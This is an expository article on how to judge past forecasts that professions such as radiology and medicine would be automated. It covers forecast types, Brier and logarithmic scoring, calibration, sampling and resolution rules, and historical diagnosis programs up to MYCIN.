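# How well past forecasts that professions would soon be automated have held up

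## What such a forecast claims and how calibration is measured

Since the 1950s, scientists, investors and economists have predicted the year by which computers would diagnose patients, translate documents, research case law or write software as well as the people paid to do it. Many of those dates have now passed, but the forecasts are hard to assess because the word "automated" covers several different events and few forecasters said how sure they were.

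A forecast about radiologists, the doctors who read X-rays and other medical images, has both problems. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made it on 27 October 2016 at a Creative Destruction Lab conference at the Rotman School of Management in Toronto. Hinton is a pioneer of deep learning, in which layered networks of simple computing units learn from examples. As the podcast Data Skeptic quotes him, he said "People should stop training radiologists now", because "in five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He called this "completely obvious", then added that "it might be ten years". Mukherjee's *AI versus MD* (2017) quotes him making the same forecast with the same hedge.

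People have since retold Hinton's forecast as several different forecasts. A radiologist in training wrote in The New Republic that Hinton had predicted the job would be obsolete by the time of the article. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports his forecast as saying that AI would be able to do everything a radiologist can within five years. It also reports that Hinton later told the New York Times he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

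### Four things "automated" can mean

A *capability claim* is a forecast that a machine will match or beat professionals at a defined task under test conditions. Researchers can settle such a claim about radiology by giving the software and a panel of radiologists the same scans, with the diagnoses already established, and counting the errors. How soon the claim comes true depends heavily on the task. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, points to CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists, but this was only one disease in one type of image. *RADAR*, a model trained on more than 400,000 abdominal CT examinations, covers 146 kinds of finding, and its developers conclude that a generalist system can match human experts. Either result could count as "better than" or "as good as" radiologists, though neither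 covers everything radiologists read. Test results also somewhat overstate how well the software would perform elsewhere. Mousa reports that accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals.

A *deployment claim* is a forecast that machines will do the task in ordinary practice without a professional checking each case. In radiology, the evidence for it is the share of scans in a given country and year that went out with a report no radiologist had checked. Software that marks suspicious areas for a doctor who then signs the report does not count, however many hospitals use it. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara won European clearance for a system that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). At least one radiologist still reads any mammogram that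 is not clearly normal (Pixel Magazine, 2026, *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista*). Vara estimates that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so the number that no radiologist reads could become large. But the clearance only permits this use, and testing a deployment claim requires figures on how often it happens.

An *employment claim* is a forecast that the number of people working in the profession will fall because of machines. A labour-force survey can show a fall, but showing that machines caused it takes more evidence, since a cut in what insurers pay for scans might also shrink the profession. The count also has to cover the right people. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* mentions that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, but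 that is only one employer. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) discusses Hinton's forecast alongside a shortfall of roughly 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but technologists take the images, and Hinton was talking about the doctors who read them.

A *disappearance claim* is a forecast that the profession will cease to exist or need no new entrants. A simple test is to count training places, which should fall if hospitals no longer need new radiologists. In 2025 American diagnostic radiology programmes offered 1,208 places, a record according to Mousa. Hinton's advice to stop training people makes sense only if something close to a disappearance claim is true. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, distinguishes this advice from Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task. He thinks Hinton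 was well placed to make the prediction, but knew much less about regulation, insurance and the rest of a radiologist's job, on which the advice depended.

So Hinton's forecast came true about a year later if it was a capability claim about pneumonia, but was wrong after both five and ten years if it was a disappearance claim. Some of the four claims can come true without the others, so they are not stages that differ only in timing. Autonomous software could read half of all scans while cheaper scanning raises demand enough to keep every radiologist busy. Employment could also fall without autonomous software if assistive tools let each radiologist read twice as many scans and demand stays flat.

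Research on automation has the same problem as conference remarks. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the methods economists and others use to predict which work AI will automate. Most rate whether AI could do a task in principle and leave out costs, incentives and the reorganisation of work. Many also fail to distinguish between a machine that does the whole task and one that makes the worker faster. Researchers who produce such ratings are not forecasting employment, though readers may take the ratings that way.

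### Probability, resolution and calibration

A *probability forecast* attaches a number between 0 and 1 to an event, as in "an 80% chance by the end of 2030". Its *resolution criterion* is the observable fact, with a date and a data source, that decides whether the event happened. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked for the track record of forecasts of ten years or more, gives examples with and without such a criterion. A 1972 forecast put the carbon dioxide concentration at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can check against the measurement. A 1964 forecast was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but nobody can tell what accuracy would have counted as reliable. For a forecast that radiologists will disappear, a usable criterion might be that American radiology residency programmes offer fewer than half as many places in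 2021 as in 2016, according to the body that publishes the annual figures.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will occur. Researchers measure calibration by grouping many forecasts by stated probability and comparing each group's probability with the share of its events that came true. This requires stated probabilities, because a person whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance but overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Open Philanthropy found that long-range forecasters seldom state probabilities.

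A single forecast can be accurate, but calibration can only be measured over many, because it compares the probabilities a forecaster gave with how often the events happened. One event has a frequency of either 0% or 100%, so a person who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads would look badly calibrated on every toss. Even ten forecasts are too few to measure calibration well. If someone's 90% forecasts come true nine times in ten over the long run, independently of one another, there is still a 26% chance that two or more out of ten will fail and a 35% chance that all ten will come true. Forecasts about automation are also rarely independent. If deep learning stalls, all the forecasts that relied on it fail together, so twenty of them may provide little more information than a few.

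### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

A score can assess one forecast, and its average can assess many. The Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is each stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 90% chance scores 0.9² = 0.81, while one who gave it 60% scores 0.6² = 0.36. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25, whatever happens. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* notes that Brier's original formula adds up the errors on both outcomes, the event happening and not happening, which doubles every score. Anyone comparing published scores has to check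 which version was used.

The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Again, lower is better. The forecaster who said 90% gave the failure a probability of 10%, so the score is −ln(0.1), or 2.303.

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event fails | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
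| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.511 | 0.916 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.605 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most in how they treat near-certainty. Raising a forecast from 90% to 99% for an event that doesn't happen adds only 0.17 to the Brier score, which can never exceed 1, but doubles the logarithmic score. At 100% the logarithmic penalty is infinite, so a single wrong forecast makes the forecaster's average infinitely bad. This makes the logarithmic score hard to apply to old forecasts about professions, because so many of them stated flatly that something would happen.

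Both scores give a forecaster reason to be honest. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance gets a better expected Brier score by stating 70% (0.21) than by stating 100% (0.30). If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for the honest answer and 0.30 for the exaggeration, so the forecaster would do better to exaggerate. Statisticians call a score proper when the honest answer has an expected score at least as good as any other answer's.

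The Brier score also reflects how well a forecaster distinguishes between times when an event will happen and times when it won't, which calibration does not measure. Suppose an event happens in every even-numbered year and in no odd one. A forecaster who says 50% each year is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which years will have the event, and scores 0.25. A forecaster who says 75% before even years and 25% before odd ones is miscalibrated, because the events given 75% always happen, but is far more useful and gets a better score of 0.0625.

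A low Brier score may still come from easy questions. Someone who said every year that radiologists had a 1% chance of vanishing within a year would have a nearly perfect score. The Brier skill score accounts for this by comparing the forecaster with a reference method, such as always stating the historical average. It is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the reference method's score. A forecaster who scores 0.20 against a reference of 0.25 has a skill score of 0.2, and a negative skill score means the reference method did better.

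A forecast whose meaning is in dispute has no single score. Suppose, for illustration, that "completely obvious" means 95%. On a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), Hinton's forecast for the five years to October 2021 then scores 0.0025 if it is read as a claim about AI's ability to diagnose pneumonia, and 0.9025 if it is read as a claim that radiologists would disappear.

### Direction of error and degree of confidence

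A forecast is *too early* if the event happens later than predicted and *too late* if it happens sooner. It is *overconfident* if the forecaster states it with more certainty than the record of such forecasts supports, and *underconfident* if with less. People often confuse the direction of the error with the error in confidence, perhaps because the best-known failures were both too early and stated with great certainty.

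In an invented example, four people forecast in 2000 when software will first pass a certain professional examination, and it passes in 2020. Each person gives a most likely year and a probability that the true date will fall within five years of it. Past forecasts of this kind were that close about half the time, so the record supports 50% confidence.

| | Overconfident | Underconfident |
|---|---|---|
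| Too early | "2010, and I am 95% sure of 2005 to 2015" | "2018, but I give 2013 to 2023 only 20%" |
| Too late | "2035, and I am 95% sure of 2030 to 2040" | "2022, but I give 2017 to 2027 only 20%" |

Someone who is regularly too early should move the dates back, while someone who is overconfident should widen the range around them, which may not change the central date. An overconfident forecaster can still get the date right by luck. A fifth person who named 2019 with 95% certainty would have been nearly right about the date but much more certain than the record justified.

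The Decoder called the radiology forecast "wildly overconfident". According to AuntMinnie, Hinton thinks he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction. Both assessments may be correct, but the miss alone cannot establish overconfidence, which depends on how often people who made similar forecasts with as much certainty turned out to be right. When a predicted event has still not happened, as with the disappearance of radiologists, the missed date shows that the forecast failed but not how early it was or whether the event will ever happen.

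### Reference classes, base rates and transformative AI

A *reference class* is a set of past cases judged similar enough to a new one for their results to inform a forecast. One example is all forecasts that a machine would take over a medical specialist's diagnostic work by a stated date. Different judgments about what counts as similar can lead to very different forecasts.

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class. If 4 of 20 such forecasts came true by their dates, the base rate is 20%. A forecaster with a new case might start at 20% and adjust for how that case differs from the earlier ones.

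*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition depends on the AI's effects, not on how it works, so a system could beat professionals on every test and not yet qualify if hospitals, firms and governments had barely begun to use it.

Most forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive can't be scored yet because their dates haven't passed. Forecasts about professions are among the most similar ones whose dates have passed, and people on several sides of the argument cite them. Technology executives at Davos and a White House paper on AI and the economy both mentioned radiology in January 2026, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), which carries a CNN report. O'Donnell and Jones conclude from radiology that people should be humble about predicting which jobs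 AI will eliminate. Knowable Magazine gives Hinton more credit, saying he was right that software would match or exceed radiologists' performance but may have misjudged the job market.

Gans makes the most explicit argument for reading one profession as a signal about others. Radiology looked unusually exposed because it has digital images, plentiful data and a task that comes down to recognising patterns. If even radiologists are thriving, workers in less exposed jobs have some reason for confidence. Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, which may die for some other reason but whose survival means the air is safe, and adds that the signal is far from perfect. The comparison is weak evidence about timelines, because a living canary shows only that the air is safe now and the dispute is about what will happen later. Most of the radiology models Mousa describes look for a single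 finding in one type of image, and Mousa acknowledges that a sharp increase in AI's capabilities could change the outcome.

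## Collecting forecasts and deciding whether they came true

Anyone who scores old forecasts has to decide which ones to include, what each forecaster meant and which facts would show whether the forecast came true. Each decision can change the result, so the scorer should write down the rules before looking at any outcomes.

### Choosing the sample

People remember spectacular failures better than forecasts that quietly came true. A list of famous failures would give a failure rate of 100%, whatever the true rate.

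The programmer Dan Luu avoided this by taking futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones. Luu left out six people on the list, including the physicist Stephen Hawking, most of whose predictions lay too far ahead to grade. Of the others, only three made enough checkable predictions to get a percentage. Patrick Dixon got 10% right, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had credited Kurzweil with 86%, counting predictions off by a year or two as correct. Luu graded the list Diamandis cited and found 4 of 59 predictions right.

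Luu then picked some accurate forecasters from memory for comparison. Steve Yegge, a programmer, got about half of his 2004 predictions about the software industry right. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his bets, mostly by taking the safe side against people with wild opinions. Luu concludes that accurate forecasters usually know their subject in depth. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that futurists did badly, because successful forecasters picked from memory will have things in common whether or not those things helped. Luu acknowledges the problem, but points out that Yegge continued to be accurate after Luu first noticed him.

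Graders also disagree about near misses. Arb Research, which assessed predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, put ambiguous predictions and near misses in one category. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy left that category out and judged futurists more kindly than Luu did. Luu leaves out only the ambiguous predictions and counts near misses as wrong. If 100 forecasts included 30 hits, 40 clear failures and 30 near misses, Karnofsky's method would give 43% right and Luu's would give 30%. Scorers of dated forecasts about professions can record both whether the event happened by the deadline and how many years late it was.

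Including only forecasts whose deadlines have passed biases the sample toward people who expected change soonest. If one person predicted in 2016 that a profession would vanish by 2021 and another predicted 2045, a scorer working in 2026 would count the first forecast as a failure and leave out the second. It is better to select forecasts by the year people made them and report how many have not yet reached their deadlines.

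Sceptics may also be missing because they wrote less. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, found that most early publications in the field didn't mention how fast it would progress. He suggests that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. He also warns that a collection of 65 predictions of human-level AI leans towards people who were easy to find, and 23 of the predictions come from a single series of interviews.

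One workable rule for collecting forecasts about professions would be to read every issue of a few trade journals from every fifth year. The collector would record every statement that puts a date on automation, including predictions that it will not happen by a given date.

### Finding the original wording

In 1960 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won the Nobel Prize in Economics, wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a failed prediction, but they cite different dates and books for it. Boys Who Cried AI's *Herbert A. Simon*, an entry on a website that lists failed predictions, dates it to 1965, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985. *This week in The History of AI* attributes it to a different book. Simon's forecast failed by either deadline, but a five-year difference could easily change the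 verdict in a closer case.

The missing context matters more. Simon's sentence begins with "technologically", and the next one begins with "economically". There he says people will keep their greatest comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

Comparative advantage means being relatively better at something, even if someone else is better in absolute terms. Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 100 invoices or handle 2 client meetings, while a person can check 1 invoice or handle 1 meeting. The machine is better at both, but in the time it spends on one meeting it could check 50 invoices, while the person could check only one. If machine time is scarce, it makes sense for people to handle the meetings. Comparative advantage helps determine who should do which job, but it does not guarantee that the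 person's wage will be high.

Simon's sentence predicted what machines would be able to do by 1980, and it was wrong. Muehlhauser quotes the AI historian Daniel Crevier, who wrote that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine seemed no closer than a decade earlier. But Simon also argued in 1965, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, that automation would not shrink the labour force in the long run. The economist Richard Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, thinks the predictions in the 1960 paper "hold up remarkably well", unlike Simon's better-known ones about AI research. This is one reader's general impression, but it is a good reason to record the passage as two forecasts, one about what machines can do and one about which jobs people keep.

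It is unclear whether Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, made the forecast attributed to him. A Life magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), quotes him as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". According to Muehlhauser, Minsky denied this as soon as he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot in the article, said that Darrach described demonstrations that never took place. Darrach also calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Boys Who Cried AI counts the quotation as a failed prediction without mentioning Minsky's denial.

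Minsky's denial is not conclusive either. He had an obvious reason to disown an embarrassing forecast, and in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy of the rebuttal. A safer quotation comes from Minsky's 1967 book, where he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A scorer can use that sentence, list the Life quotation separately as disputed, and check whether including it changes the overall result.

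Later editions can also mislead by changing a forecast's date. Luu points out that the biologist Paul Ehrlich opened a 1968 book by predicting mass famines in the 1970s, then changed this to "1970s and 1980s". A revised date should count as a new forecast, and the old forecast should still be judged by its original deadline.

### Turning words into probabilities and dates

Few old forecasts include a probability, so someone has to supply one. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues proposed inferring it from the forecaster's language, and tried this on fourteen documents about politics, in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012). *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) uses the same method to compare experts' reports with a prediction market, where people bet on events. Scorers can then calculate Brier scores for forecasts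 that gave no probability, but the scores depend on readers' guesses about what the forecaster meant.

Different people use "likely" for very different probabilities. A fixed table for converting words to probabilities makes scorers consistent with one another, but Dhami and Mandel point out in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* that giving words numerical ranges does not make them precise. It is therefore best to score each forecast at a central value and at both ends of a range. The values below are a convention a scorer could adopt.

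| Wording | Probability | Range | Brier score if the event fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Certain", "obvious", "no doubt" | 95% | 85–99% | 0.90 (0.72–0.98) |
| "Will", with no qualification | 90% | 70–99% | 0.81 (0.49–0.98) |
| "Likely", "probably", "I expect" | 70% | 55–85% | 0.49 (0.30–0.72) |
| "Unlikely" | 30% | 15–45% | 0.09 (0.02–0.20) |
| "May", "might", "could" | None | None | Not scored |

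A plain "will" gets a wide range because it is often a manner of speaking. Statements with "may" get no score because they are true whether or not the event happens. Luu left them out for that reason, while Arb Research marked at least one prediction that something "may well" happen as clearly right. Under this rule, Hinton's "in five years" gets a score but his "it might be ten years" does not. The record should still include the hedge, because it suggests that he was less certain than "completely obvious" implies.

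Scorers also need a rule for forecasts that give no exact date. One option is to read "soon" as ten years and "a generation" as thirty, which gives Minsky's 1967 forecast a deadline of 1997. Scorers can repeat the calculation with shorter and longer periods to see whether the result changes. Forecasts that give no timeframe at all should stay in the sample, marked as undated, because leaving them out would hide how common they are.

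If a forecast has a condition and the condition fails, the forecast is void. Muehlhauser quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1959 that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, provided it came within a century. That gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. Someone who thinks today's language models qualify can already mark the forecast as too early. Otherwise, it may take until 2059 to find out whether the forecast was wrong or void.

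Some forecasts can't be scored even with these rules. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives seven reasons why he learned so little from old forecasts of ten years or more. Two are missing probabilities and vague wording, as in a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might mean machines that can play chess or machines that can do nearly everything. The other five are:

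- The data needed to check a precise forecast may be missing. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The two sources that researchers found disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.
- There is usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, such as extending the existing trend, so it is hard to tell how difficult they were.
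- Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent studies ever went back to check them.
- Few studies were designed to show why one forecasting method did better than another.
- Past forecasts may differ too much from the ones people need to make now.

Only some of these problems can be fixed after the fact. If employment figures go back far enough, a scorer can extend the trend from the ten years before a forecast and check whether the forecast was more accurate than the extended trend. But a scorer can't recover a probability that the forecaster never had in mind.

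### Choosing the outcome measure

Employment claims are harder to check than capability or deployment claims, because several measures seem reasonable and they can point in opposite directions.

An occupation's headcount, the obvious measure for checking a forecast, can fall without anyone losing work. Suppose a country has 100,000 translators and its statistics office moves 15,000 of them, who mostly correct machine output, into a new occupation called language technicians. The recorded number of translators falls by 15%. Reclassifications like this affect long runs of American occupational data. The best way to correct for them is to use a year in which the office classified the same people under both the old and new systems. Headcount in one country also falls when employers send the work abroad. To separate offshoring from automation, a scorer needs figures on imports of the service or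 on employment in the countries that took over the work.

A profession can grow in total while shrinking relative to the population. If the number of lawyers rises by 10% while the population rises by 15%, there are about 4% fewer lawyers per person. That confirms a forecast of "fewer lawyers" only if the forecast meant lawyers per person, so the scorer should decide from its wording which measure to use before seeing the figures.

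Total hours worked are often a better measure than headcount, because a freelance translator who has little or no work left may still report translation as their occupation. But data on hours usually come from surveys, and people may forget or misreport how much they worked.

Average wages can rise as a profession shrinks. If a firm has 50 junior staff earning $40,000 and 50 senior staff earning $100,000, the average is $70,000. If software then replaces half the juniors, the average rises to $80,000, although a quarter of the jobs have gone and nobody has had a raise. Wage data are more informative when they track the same people over time or compare workers with equal experience.

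Job vacancies tend to react to automation sooner than employment does, since a firm can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. But vacancies also fall in recessions and rise when many people quit, and one job may appear in several advertisements. A scorer could compare vacancies in the profession with vacancies in similar work that machines can't yet do.

The share of a job's tasks that machines perform depends on how someone lists those tasks. A machine might do nine of a job's ten tasks while the tenth takes up 80% of the working day. Weighting tasks by the time they took before automation helps, but it misses new tasks that people take on afterwards.

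Even a correct figure for the share of tasks does not settle what happens to employment, because demand may rise when costs fall. The total human hours in a profession are the number of jobs done multiplied by the human hours each job takes:

H = Q × h

If software cuts the hours each job takes by 60%, total hours stay the same when customers order 2.5 times as many jobs, since 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. If orders double, total hours fall by 20%, and if they triple, total hours rise by 20%. The forecast about the technology could be correct in all three cases.

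In the 1960s, Simon and the economist Robert Heilbroner disagreed about whether demand across the whole economy had a limit. *Automation Anxiety* (2013) recounts that Simon expected the average family income to reach $28,000 in 1966 dollars after the turn of the century, and thought families would have plenty of uses for it. Heilbroner replied that the same growth would bring $224,000 within a century, and that demand would surely stop growing before then. Demand is more likely to level off for a single profession than for the whole economy. Few people want a second tax return, however cheap, but companies might commission far more software if it cost half as much.

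For most employment claims, a sensible first measure is total paid hours per person in the population, counted across the whole market the forecaster had in mind. If nobody has collected hours, the scorer can use headcount. The scorer should also choose a second measure before seeing the data and report both, because someone who picks from five measures afterward can usually find one that supports either verdict.

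### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A self-defeating forecast causes people to act in ways that help prevent what it predicted. If a famous scientist announces that machines will soon replace a profession, students may train for something else. Some years later, employers may be unable to find enough staff, partly because of the forecast.

The same episode can look like a successful forecast if the scorer uses headcount. The number of workers falls, as the forecast predicted, but because the warning deterred trainees rather than because machines replaced workers. Wages and unfilled vacancies help to distinguish these causes. If machines are replacing workers, employers want fewer of them, which should put downward pressure on pay, whereas a shortage of trainees should push both pay and unfilled vacancies up.

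A shortage after a warning does not prove that the warning caused it, since an ageing population or a cut in training budgets could do the same. Several kinds of evidence would make the case stronger:

- Applications fall soon after the warning and were not already falling.
- They fall more than in similar professions that the warning did not mention.
- The fall is larger among students who heard the warning, and surveys find that it influenced their choice.
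- The shortage begins only after the missing students would have finished training.

The number of applicants is better evidence than the number of training places of whether Hinton put anyone off radiology. The record number of American radiology places in 2025 shows only that hospitals wanted trainees.

The size of the effect also has to be plausible. Suppose a profession has 30,000 members and takes in 1,000 new ones a year. If a warning deters 20% of entrants for three years, the profession ends up with 600 fewer members, or 2%. This could worsen an existing shortage, but if employers are short of 15% of the staff they need, most of the shortage has other causes.

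### A record card

Two people should separately fill in a card for each forecast, then compare their cards. The percentage on which they agree can be misleading when most forecasts have the same outcome. If both mark 85% of forecasts as failures, they would agree on 74.5% by chance (0.85² + 0.15²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If they agree on 90% of forecasts, kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When the two disagree, they should rewrite the rule that caused the disagreement and apply the new version to every card.

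The card below uses Simon's sentence about what machines would be able to do. His forecast about which jobs people would keep needs a separate card.

| Field | Rule | Simon's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Route into the sample | Name the sampling rule, or write "famous" and leave the forecast out of success rates | Famous |
| Wording | Copy the exact words and the surrounding passage from the earliest publication | 1960 paper, including the passage on comparative advantage |
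| Attribution | Own text, recording, someone else's report, or disputed | Own text |
| Type of claim | Capability, deployment, employment or disappearance, with a separate card for each | Capability |
| Scope | Profession, task and country | All work, no country named |
| Deadline | 31 December of the last year in the forecast, using the date rules if it is vague | 31 December 1980 |
| Condition | Copy it, or write "none" | None |
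| Probability | Use the forecaster's number, or the conversion table | 90%, range 70–99% |
| Resolution criterion | State the deciding fact and the data source | False if technical accounts from 1980 show any ordinary job that no machine could do |
| Second measure | Choose one for employment claims before looking at the data | Not applicable |
| Outcome | Happened, did not happen, void, still open or impossible to decide | Did not happen |
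| Brier score | Calculate it at the central value and both ends of the range | 0.81 (0.49–0.98) |
| Years of error | Actual year minus forecast year, or "event still to come" | Event still to come |
| Other explanations | List recoding, offshoring, population, demand and effects of the forecast itself, with evidence for each | Not applicable |

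## Doctors: forecasts since 1959

Most people who first predicted that computers would diagnose disease expected doctors to use the machines, and few expected doctors to lose their jobs. *The Use of Electronic Computers to Aid in Medical Diagnosis* (Ledley and Lusted, 1959) said computers could help a doctor compare possible diagnoses and choose between treatments. It added a warning that researchers still had much to do to try the methods in practice.

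Their approach used Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a certain symptom occurs in 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. Of 1,000 patients, 9 with the disease and 99 without it will have the symptom. The symptom therefore raises the probability of the disease from 1% to 9 in 108, or about 8%. A computer could repeat this for hundreds of diseases, provided somebody had recorded how often each symptom occurs with each disease.

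Some of their contemporaries were bolder. By 1959 Keeve Brodman, a psychiatrist at Cornell, believed that the interpretation of symptoms could be "so completely defined that it can be carried out by a machine". His team tested a diagnostic program on nearly 6,000 outpatients. *Digital Futures Past* (Greene and Lea, 2019) quotes Brodman and describes a second Cornell team, which hoped a computer would improve on the textbooks by learning from patient data. By 1969 that team conceded that it could promise at most a program that matched the textbooks, and only for blood diseases, which are relatively easy to diagnose step by step.

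During this period, computers became so good at reading electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, that people no longer think of this as computer diagnosis, as Greene and Lea point out. Anyone who collects forecasts by looking for famous failures will probably miss this success.

### Two pictures of 2012

In 1962 the Institute of Radio Engineers turned 50, and the editor of its journal asked senior members to imagine 2012, according to Radio-Electronics' *Electronics in 2012 AD* (1962). Two of the replies were about medicine.

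Vladimir Zworykin, a television pioneer, imagined a visit to a family doctor who had a central diagnostic computer and a lifelong electronic record of each patient. The computer would save the doctor enough time to care for the whole person again. *Electronics and Health Care Revisited* (Ackerman, 2000) compared this forecast with medical practice 38 years later. Several diagnostic programs existed by then, but doctors accepted them only as assistants, and most doctors barely had time to make a considered diagnosis. Electronic records have since largely replaced paper in the United States, but Greene and Lea found in 2019 that hospitals still struggled to exchange them and that doctors spent more time on documentation because of them. Zworykin was partly right about the equipment, but it has not saved doctors the time he expected.

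Zworykin never predicted that doctors would disappear. He complained of the "misconception" that he and his colleagues wanted to replace the doctor with a calculating machine. In 1960 he estimated that 10¹³ bits of memory would hold the medical records of everyone on Earth. That is enough for about 400 letters of text per person, or for 100,000 PET scans in total, using Greene and Lea's figure for the size of a scan.

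The other reply came from Lusted, by then head of the US government's first programme to computerise biology and medicine. *The Other 2012 Prophecy* (November, 2012) quotes it at length. Lusted expected compact artificial hearts, kidneys and livers, and by 2000 a regular health check at home, through equipment linked to a medical centre. Neither the organs nor the home checks arrived on time, though he was largely right that surgeons would look inside the body through flexible optical fibres. In his forecast for 2012, diagnostic computers help "the few available doctors" in poorer countries. He also wrote that parents would be able to choose a child's sex with "about 90 per cent probability of success", but that figure is the success rate of the imagined procedure, not his confidence in the forecast.

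The editor had asked for imagination, so a scorer should treat these statements as less certain than an ordinary "will". A probability of 70%, the low end of the range for that word, seems fair.

Hospitals had trouble with computers long before anyone could test the forecasts for 2012. In 1962 Massachusetts General Hospital and the computer firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman began a project to put patient records online. The system was offline for hours at a time. Octo Barnett, who led the hospital's side, later said the programs worked only for days or weeks at a time, while his research staff ran them alongside the normal system. In 1968 he wrote that full hospital automation was "as much a mirage" as it had been a decade earlier. He blamed the failure partly on the technology and partly on doctors and engineers who did not understand each other's work.

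### From assistance to extinction

In *Medicine and the Computer* (1970), William Schwartz, a professor of medicine, went further than Ledley and Lusted. He wrote that computing would "probably" matter most by "augmenting and, in some cases, largely replacing" doctors' intellectual work. Writing with two computer scientists in 1987, he recalled the forecast as saying that computers would be a powerful extension of the doctor's intellect by 2000. The date therefore applies most clearly to the prediction that computers would assist doctors, and attaching it to "largely replacing" makes Schwartz sound more extreme.

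A forecast that computers will assist doctors is neither a deployment claim nor an employment claim, since the doctor still checks each case and keeps the job. It is also hard to judge whether such a forecast came true. Diagnostic programs were on sale by 2000, but whether they were a "powerful" extension of anyone's intellect is a matter of opinion, and Ackerman's account suggests they were not.

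Two other doctors did predict that their profession would disappear. Jerrold Maxmen published *The Post-Physician Era* in 1976, and Stanley Lesse published a similar book in 1981. McConnell (1983), in *A 20–20 Vision*, summarised the two books for hospital pharmacists. According to this summary, they predicted that private medical practice would vanish in the first decade of the 21st century, that "medics" with much less training would assist diagnostic machines, and that by about 2025 there would be no physicians. McConnell concluded that hospital pharmacists would lose nearly all their clinical work as well.

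Maxmen's reasoning was more careful than the forecast suggests. He expected patients to get used to being treated by nurses and other staff with a computer's help, and doctors to willingly give up any task that those staff and a computer did better. But he was also recommending the change, as a "desirable alternative solution" to America's health care crisis, which may have led him to overstate how likely it was. *On the Prospects for a (Deep) Learning Health Care System* (2018) revisited Maxmen's forecast with seven years to go and judged the mass extinction of physicians still unlikely.

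### How MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 worked

While Maxmen and Lesse were writing, researchers were building programs that made such forecasts look plausible. MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford, recommended antibiotics for serious infections using several hundred if-then rules taken from specialists. One rule was, roughly, that if a bacterium is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen and does not hold a certain stain, it is probably *Bacteroides*, with a strength of 0.6.

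MYCIN worked backward from its goal. To choose a treatment, it had to determine whether a harmful organism was present, so it searched for rules that could establish that, then for rules that could establish their conditions, and prompted the doctor for any facts it could not work out. When two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so strengths of 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. It accepted a conclusion once the combined strength passed a threshold.

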